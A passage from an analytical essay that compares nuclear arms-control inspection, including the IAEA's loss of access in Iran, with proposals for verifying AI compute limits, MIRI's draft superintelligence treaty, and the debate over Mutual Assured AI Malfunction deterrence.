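| Arrangement | Level reached | What states gave up | What they kept |
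|---|---|---|---|
| The agreements of 1972 | 2 | The freedom to build more launchers or hide them from satellites | Closed territory |
| INF and New START | 3 | Some missiles and warheads, and the right to keep the rival's inspectors out | The right to withdraw |
| NPT, for states without nuclear weapons | 3 | The right to build a bomb and to keep nuclear material uninspected | Civilian nuclear power and the right to withdraw |
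| NPT, for the five nuclear states | Little more than 2 | The freedom to help others get the bomb | Their arsenals |
| Additional Protocol | 3, with wider access | More information and more privacy | The choice of whether to sign |
| Euratom | 4 over companies, and formally 5 over civilian material | Title to the material and some control over nuclear firms | The use of the material, and all military material |

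### Inspectors in Iran

Iran belongs to the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that a government cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. This account comes from a text that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published as Grossi's report of 13 November 2026.

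IAEA head Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections. Grossi (2025) told the agency's board that by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the American and Israeli attacks had not damaged. On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Iran's representative, Najafi (2025), told the board that the attacks were to blame for the situation.

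Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. In a June statement for the IAEA (2026), Grossi spoke of the conflict's "detrimental effect" on safeguards. In September inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

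Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency assumes is enough for a bomb. Iran would probably enrich the uranium further before making a bomb and lose some in the process. The agency can no longer say where this uranium is or whether it is still intact.

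On 18 November 2026 Grossi said he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. Days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Grossi's statement does not mean that Iran is building a bomb, and in October he had said that he saw no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild those sites.

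Inspections in Iran worked better for gathering information than for controlling the nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a figure for Iran's uranium stockpile until the bombing began, and its loss of access afterwards was a clear warning. Neither the agency's board nor the UN Security Council restored that access. Israel and the United States decided for themselves to use force. Their attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants but made it much harder to find out what had happened to the uranium.

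The dispute also brought back Baruch's question about the veto. When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. If a participant in the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto further relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China called the result invalid. Governments had avoided the veto in this one case by agreeing to the procedure in advance, but they still could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions.

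### How the five arguments fit this record

These events give Craig's view a good deal of support. The governments of 1946 feared hidden bomb programmes, as he would expect, and nobody can force Iran to let inspectors in. The reductions since 1986, from about 70,000 nuclear warheads worldwide to about 12,000, fit his view less well, because the United States and Russia made most of them without a common authority over them. Craig can reply that states gave up only what they could spare, since the remaining weapons could still destroy both countries. Wendt's theory is harder to reconcile with these events, because American and Russian inspection rights grew for decades and then disappeared. His theory allows for setbacks, so this loss would contradict it only if it proved permanent.

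Waltz and other deterrence theorists stress that no nuclear power has given an outside body control of its arsenal. Even South Africa, which gave up its bombs, dismantled them itself before it let international inspectors check the programme. Waltz's theory does less to explain why so few other countries wanted a bomb. Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, but Sweden belonged to no alliance when it gave up its bomb programme in the 1960s. The superpowers also let inspectors watch their missile factories, which deterrence didn't require. Schelling's version of deterrence theory, which includes arms control, explains those inspections better than Waltz's.

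The INF inspections are Deudney's best evidence, because two armed rivals opened secret sites to each other without either coming to rule the other. The consultants of 1946 also anticipated him by proposing to balance nuclear plants among countries. But the treaties lasted only while both governments valued them, and none gave a court or a second authority any say over the use of a weapon. The record supports Deudney on what rivals can inspect, but restraint has not so far deepened over time as he hoped.

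Bostrom's argument concerns a technology much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that controlling atomic energy would be vastly harder if it came from clay or iron, and they were hopeful because it required uranium. Nuclear history shows that governments can watch a scarce material without watching everyone, which is a reason not to use mass surveillance for any technology with a similar bottleneck. Iraq's secret programme is evidence against relying on the bottleneck alone.

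The NPT fits the claim that dangerous technology concentrates power in leading states, because it recognised five countries' weapons and barred all other members from having them. The United States could also bomb Iran's enrichment plants without asking the IAEA board or the UN Security Council. Even so, the leading states could not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building bombs. The nuclear record gives almost no support to the view that companies will replace governments. Baruch wanted to leave uranium mining to private business, but governments kept control of the weapons and of the rules for nuclear companies.

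## Whether AI computing can be inspected as nuclear material is

Some researchers hope that inspectors could track AI chips much as they track plutonium and enriched uranium. Whether that would work depends largely on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model, and that number is probably falling.

### What an inspector has to find

The amounts that concern IAEA inspectors, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, depend largely on physics, so inspectors can use the same figures for decades. The material also gives off radiation that instruments can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but was allowed. The paper adds that no comparable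 method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

An AI inspector can look for chips, electricity use, training runs or finished models. Chips have serial numbers, but radiation detectors can't pick up smuggled ones. A data centre's power supply is much harder to hide, though a centre that forecasts the weather may use as much electricity as one that trains AI. A training run leaves hardly any physical trace. An inspector can estimate from spent reactor fuel how long it was in the reactor, but a chip looks the same before and after a banned training run.

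The finished model is the hardest to control because it is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a suggestion that the copying of such large files may be somewhat easier to detect. But no inspector could prove that a government had deleted every copy. Most proposals therefore try to stop a dangerous model before or during training, while it still depends on many chips.

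### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the developer needs:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 145,000 chips

The size of the run is illustrative, at about 170 times the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024. The chip speed is based on Nvidia's H100, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The calculation assumes that chips reach about 40 per cent of that speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

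An H100 draws 700 watts. Doubling that to 1.4 kilowatts, as a rough allowance for cooling, networking and the rest of the servers, gives a total of about 200 megawatts, roughly what 165,000 average American homes use. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $4.5 billion. A developer could use fewer chips and take longer. With 20,000 chips, it would need about two years.

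Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, the number of chips needed would fall by a factor of 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) over five years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed for the same ability after five years | Power | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
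|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 200 MW | $4.5 billion |
| Twofold | 4,500 | 6 MW | $140 million |
| Threefold | 600 | 0.8 MW | $19 million |
| Sixfold | 19 | 27 kW | $600,000 |

These rates are very uncertain. Ho's central estimate was that the compute needed halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the sixfold rate is slightly above the range. The study measured how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and nobody knows whether the same rate applies to skill at hacking or biology, or will continue into the 2030s. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold.

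Other developments could further reduce the number of chips needed. New chips are faster than the H100, and distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, takes much less compute than training the large model did.

A 200-megawatt site is visible from space, but 600 chips would fit in a company's server room and 19 in a single cabinet. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspection might therefore begin with a few large sites and later extend to universities and ordinary businesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards, but a low enough threshold for inspection would eventually cover them.

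How much this matters depends on which danger a government fears. If it mainly fears that a rival will have the best model, it can keep watching the largest sites, because better methods also help the owner of 145,000 chips to train something stronger. But if it fears a particular ability, such as helping an amateur to make a virus, the number of chips needed to train a model with that ability will keep falling. Inspection could then only allow time to develop vaccines and other defences.

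Someone would also have to keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts should revise it regularly. The panel could lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute. The paper notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's compute threshold without the full Parliament's approval. A global panel with this power would bind governments to limits they had not agreed to, which is level 4. If every government had to approve each change, the limit could fall behind the technology. A falling limit therefore creates some pressure for a stronger common authority as well as for more inspection.

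### What each method can reveal

Ansari, who works on computing at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. The ratings are one person's judgement and rely on published research, so they may miss secret work by governments and chip companies.

| Method | What it reveals | Readiness, according to Ansari | Who could do the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
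| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term, though customs data are usable now | Each government, with spot checks by a rival or a common body |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | Usable now for rough detection | Each side alone for satellites; power records need the other side's cooperation |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now | Inspectors from a rival or a common body |
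| Records of workloads | What the chips have been doing | Company records are usable now; proof of training needs research | Inspectors with equipment that both sides trust |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Where a chip is and how much work it has done | Location checks are near-term; secure meters and off-switches need research | Experts from both sides; off-switches also need an agreed authority to control them |

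*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the inspector's job into two parts: checking that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and making sure that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing.

A chip registry would record each chip's manufacture, sales, movements and eventual destruction. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips finer than 14 nanometres, so a registry could start with a manageable number of sites. The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone could assemble even 100,000 of them in one place, they would complete the run in the earlier example in about 145 days.

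Satellites can spot the electrical substations and waste heat of a site with more than about 10,000 H100 chips. A government might hide such a site inside an aluminium smelter, which uses comparable amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might visit all the smelters. The United States and China could watch for large sites with their own satellites, without an international body, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers in 1972. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power data would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

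On-site inspectors can compare the chips they find with the registry. The United States and China would probably trust their own inspectors most, as the superpowers did under the INF Treaty. A shared agency would be more useful to countries that can't afford their own inspectors, or that would rather admit a neutral official than an American or Chinese one.

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing just by seeing them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Ansari cites software that used data on power and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who is trying to fool it. An owner might also disguise a large training run by dividing it into small ones. The 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to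 train BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each.

Under a stricter method, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data used in between. An inspector picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that it leads to the next copy. The two sides could do this on a small cluster of computers that they guard together, so that neither could take the weights. Current versions of the method are not provably secure.

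The inspector still has to check that the site ran no other jobs. The inspector can use power meters to help estimate the site's total computing, then subtract the declared jobs. The IAEA does a similar calculation to check for missing plutonium. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 30 days. A 10 per cent error in the total would leave about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP unexplained, as much as the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

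Mechanisms inside the chips could reduce this uncertainty. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded signal from a server at a known location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives two thousandths of a second after the server sends the signal, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system could run on several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

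Measuring a chip's work securely is harder. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. New designs would put a sealed processor beside the chip, or spread across it thousands of tiny circuits that stop it working unless they keep receiving a valid licence. Developing these designs would take 18 months to four years, and chips that use them would take about another four years to become widespread, so work begun in late 2026 would make them widespread between about 2032 and 2034. If efficiency tripled each year, a run that needs 145,000 chips today would by then need fewer than 350. Chip-based controls could still help with clusters too small for satellites to find, but only if owners no longer had enough older chips to do without the new ones.

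Governments with skilled laboratories could probably defeat the controls on a few chips. Ansari argues that this need not ruin the system, because nobody could easily alter thousands of chips that way. Like the IAEA's seals, the controls only have to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory is more worrying, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

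Staff can also reveal cheating. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: protection for whistleblowers, interviews with employees and ordinary spying. Governments could use these approaches soonest because these approaches require little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government may also be unable to show anyone else the evidence it gets by spying.

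### Trade secrets, military sites and privacy

A company's model weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and an inspector who copied them would have stolen the whole product. The usual technical solution proposed is a machine that could examine the secret data and report only whether the site had passed. But each side would worry about a machine built by the other, because an American device might send Chinese secrets to Washington and a Chinese one might pass every Chinese site.

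Baker and colleagues propose that experts from both sides vet any device that reads the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes through the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would avoid relying on a shared processor. The records would be evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need other tools to interpret them. Some chips can also run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement about it without revealing the program's contents. According to Ansari, this does not yet work across many AI chips at once, so it can't check a frontier training run. These answers to the concern about trade secrets are plausible, but nobody has shown that they work at full scale.

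Military data centres are a harder case. Nuclear agreements often exempt military material, as the Euratom treaty does, but the same exemption in an AI agreement would cover the sites that rivals fear most. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspection there, with more automatic instruments and fewer foreign visitors. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so an army could use AI at such a site but not train it. This may not work for long, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

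A government may also fear that a list of its data centres will become a list of targets. Stalin had the same worry about foreign surveys of his uranium in 1946, and Israel and the United States have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA used to inspect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips in known places would make it easier for other countries to disable them. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because a more accurate list is more useful to an attacker.

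The privacy objection concerns the customers of cloud companies, who may include hospitals and journalists. Providers could count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning near the limit without reading the customer's data. Ordinary people would also have little to fear from a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Both replies work while the limit stays high. If efficiency kept improving, home computers could eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

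### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would stop every country from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban might last for decades, until researchers knew how to build such systems safely. The team accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

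The draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in advance and get approval, but smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since nobody could recall the open-weight ones. They could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

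Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Companies could still own their chips, so this part of the plan is at level 3, well short of the international ownership the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for uranium.

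The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. But if efficiency improved threefold a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. A developer could then train it on 16 undeclared chips in about a week without having to tell anyone.

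For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where some of them work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. Watching 5,000 people is a much smaller task than Bostrom's surveillance of everyone, but it is unlike counting nuclear material. This is the weakest part of the plan because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a few people working on a completely new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

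The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. The Council could amend the treaty for all the other countries in it without their consent, so those countries would be at level 4. A technical body would run the inspections, and its head could change the limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

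The two leading powers would keep a veto over the technical body, but each would let the other block some training runs on its territory. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve in writing every run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An American company could not start a run of this size in Texas if a Chinese inspector refused. The United States would lose the right to decide for itself, as it would at level 4, but the power would go to a rival rather than to a body above both countries.

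If a government suspected that another country had a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed unanimously, that country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stronger rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote against it.

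Inspectors who arrive within 24 hours may still be too late to catch a banned training run in progress. By the team's figures, 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 1.2 days, and 100,000 could do so in less than three hours. Inspectors might find the chips idle, so they would need to treat the hidden chips as the violation, as the draft does.

Enforcement begins with measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, in countries inside or outside the treaty. The other members promise not to retaliate if the action is necessary and proportionate, and the Council reviews it afterwards. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making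 equipment, and others may still attack it if it works towards superintelligence. For most countries, the right to leave would be worth much less than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These powers are much harder to use against the United States or China. Either could block a finding that it had broken the rules, and the other would then have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power, as in the argument over Baruch's plan. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which each country would install switches in the other's data centres that could permanently shut down the chips. This would make cheating riskier, but it relies on secure hardware that does not yet exist. Each government would also have to accept that its rival could destroy much of its computing power in a crisis or by mistake.

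## Whether AI rivalry would settle into deterrence

Two governments that could each shut down the other's data centres would be in a similar position to the nuclear superpowers, with each vulnerable to the other and neither able to dominate. Nuclear rivalry settled into this kind of stalemate, and the rivals kept their independence. If AI rivalry does the same, governments will feel less pressure to share control. But if they think AI will give one of them enough power to impose its will on the rest, they will have stronger reasons to agree on limits, to attack whoever is ahead, or to try to gain that power first.

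### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They expect AI researchers to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear superpower could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state may decide not to seek sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

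MAIM is partly a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect powerful states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, because no government could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They propose making the threats more orderly. Governments would tell each other what they would not tolerate, and start with mild measures that could get harsher if the rival carried on. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack need not kill civilians. Inspections could later supplement spying.

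They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival, and its AI systems then do ten years of research in one year. If the rival continues at the old pace, it will end that year nine and a half years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a decisive one.

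In its simplest form, MAIM moves no authority above the state. Each government has a rough veto over the other's most ambitious research because it can sabotage that research. With inspections, the arrangement could reach level 3, but the threat of sabotage would still come from a rival rather than a common body.

### Whether any lead would be decisive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI could undo nuclear deterrence. He argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The collection covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but Fearon intends his argument to apply to superintelligence too.

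To destroy an enemy's second-strike capability, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile missiles and bombers at about the same time. The strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together in real conditions. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all would work only about 37 per cent of the time. The enemy could also add decoys and disconnect its weapons systems from outside networks. A near-perfect missile defence would encourage rivals to find other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia has already been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

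Fearon also doubts that rapid economic growth would help a country conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but much stronger countries cannot safely invade it. He compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A brilliant weapon design also takes time to matter, because people have to build factories to produce the weapon and train forces to use it.

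Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the ability to keep inventing new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any single weapon. This reasonably answers a list of particular defences, but it is hard to test. Fearon complains that there is no sensible way to choose a policy if people can credit AI with any ability that physics allows. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Leaving that case aside, he has the better argument about whether one nuclear power could conquer another.

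Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, which make up most of the world. An AI-equipped army could give a leading state a decisive advantage over them even if the nuclear powers remained as vulnerable to each other as before. Fearon also accepts that AI might help a country seize marginal territory or, in China's case, disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

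Wildeford rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The size of the lead is uncertain. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. RAND argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at managing AI's risks and recovering from accidents.

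But a government may attack to prevent a decisive lead even if no such lead was possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that war and peace depend on what leaders believe about AI. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential. That advice is difficult for the American government to follow, because AI companies attract investment by promising that their products will transform the world.

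### How the threat compares with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see the forbidden act? | Yes. Sensors detect a missile launch, and nobody can hide a nuclear attack on a city. | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but research methods are not. |
| Is the threshold clear? | Fairly clear. Governments know whether someone has used a nuclear weapon. | Less clear. Companies automate research gradually. |
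| Does the threat need retaliation that can survive an attack? | Yes. Without it, striking first could pay. | No. The threat is to stop the project before it succeeds. |
| Does the victim have to know who attacked? | Yes, so that it can retaliate. | Not for the sabotage to work, though the victim needs to know if it wants to retaliate. |
| How long do leaders have to decide? | About half an hour or less after a missile launch. | Months to years, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Critics fear it could be days or weeks. |

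Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on attribution, the ability to identify the attacker. They are right that a threat to sabotage an AI project may work even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But attribution also affects how often governments will attack, because a government that expects to stay hidden has less to fear from sabotaging a harmless project. Poor attribution therefore makes needless sabotage more tempting, even though it also makes the threat more believable.

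The advanced AI research that deterrence would forbid is also much more useful in peacetime than a nuclear attack. A government loses almost nothing by not bombing its rival, but if it gives up this research, it may lose new medicines and industries as well as weapons, and it will worry that others have not given up theirs.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what governments have to leave exposed. A nuclear power can reassure its rival by leaving its cities undefended while hiding its weapons well enough to retaliate. A large data centre is valuable to the economy, but a frightened rival also sees it as the source of the danger. The rival may fear it can no longer stop a bid for dominance by limited means if the owner protects the centre well, and may be tempted to attack during a quarrel over something else if the owner leaves it exposed. Mueller notes that a government can't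 maximise both the protection of its data centres and the reassurance that their vulnerability gives a rival.

### When fear would lead to an attack

On a simple view, a government will attack a rival's AI project if:

chance of a decisive lead × loss that the lead would cause > cost of the attack and any retaliation

Suppose the government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead, and 20 by attacking to prevent it. It will attack if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 20 per cent. If its spies estimate the chance at 30 per cent when it is really 5 per cent, the government will attack and lose 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If they estimate it at 10 per cent when it is really 60 per cent, the government won't attack and will face an expected loss of 60, when it would have lost only 20 by attacking.

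Even fairly good intelligence could produce many more needless attacks than necessary ones. Suppose a government suspects 1,000 times that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and is right 100 times. Its spies recognise 80 of the real cases, but they also raise the alarm in a fifth of the 900 harmless ones. If the government attacked after every alarm, it would launch 80 necessary attacks and 180 needless ones.

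| | The rival is about to gain a decisive lead | The rival is not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 |

An alarm has about a 31 per cent chance of being correct (80 out of 260). That is above the 20 per cent threshold, so the government attacks after every alarm, and 180 of the attacks are needless. It also misses 20 real cases. If better inspection cut the false alarms from 180 to 45, 64 per cent of alarms would be correct and needless attacks would fall by three-quarters, but the government would still miss the 20 real cases.

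The result also depends heavily on how much the government thinks it could lose. If it puts the loss at 1,000, it will attack whenever the chance is above 2 per cent. The chance is 20 out of 740, or about 2.7 per cent, even when its spies raise no alarm, so it would attack anyway. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would limit the harm, and the loss is only 50, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and an alarm no longer justifies an attack. A government that trusts its nuclear deterrent can therefore wait for better evidence.

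The rule assumes that an attack would work. If sabotage removed only half the danger, the threshold in the first example would double to 40 per cent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. In the war games he had seen, American and Chinese players regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them. He calls this a limited sample. A leader who expected only a delay might decide that sabotage was not worth the risk, or that only a much larger attack would be enough.

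### The argument over warning signs

Hendrycks also edits AI Frontiers, which published one of the most detailed criticisms of his proposal. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why rivals might misjudge each other's progress:

- They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or model design may matter as much. American officials professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, R1, that had needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors.
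- A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI, and spies cannot watch them all closely.
- Spying itself raises tension, because the agents who monitor a rival's research can also steal it. A government that fears sabotage has a motive to hide its progress or lie about it.

Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

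Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They think talks and inspections would make the race less dangerous than leaving each government to guess. This is a good defence of talks and inspections, but a weaker defence of threatening sabotage. Rivals would have some reason to hide their work anyway, and expecting sabotage gives them another.

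MAIM's proponents also compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but that comparison now partly weakens their case. After the June 2025 attacks on Iran, the IAEA lost track of uranium it had previously been able to measure. A country whose AI project was sabotaged might likewise move its chips and researchers somewhere harder to find. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

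The MIRI essay raises the related problem that a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but under MAIM is supposed to use the threat to obtain them. Its rival could also approach the forbidden point gradually. If AI did 60 per cent of a company's research one year, 70 per cent the next and 80 per cent the year after, no single increase would seem to justify risking war.

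According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Vague threats probably deter many attacks of this kind. But a national power failure is obvious once it happens, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing. A vague threat is more dangerous when the two sides also disagree about what has happened.

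Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But enforcing this line would block many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones. His proposal is also a way to prevent a race between advanced AI projects rather than manage one.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, is that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project by forcing the country to spend heavily on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would alert other governments to its intentions. They present MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can find something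 more stable. It is more convincing as a delaying tactic than as a source of lasting peace like the one Waltz credited to nuclear weapons.

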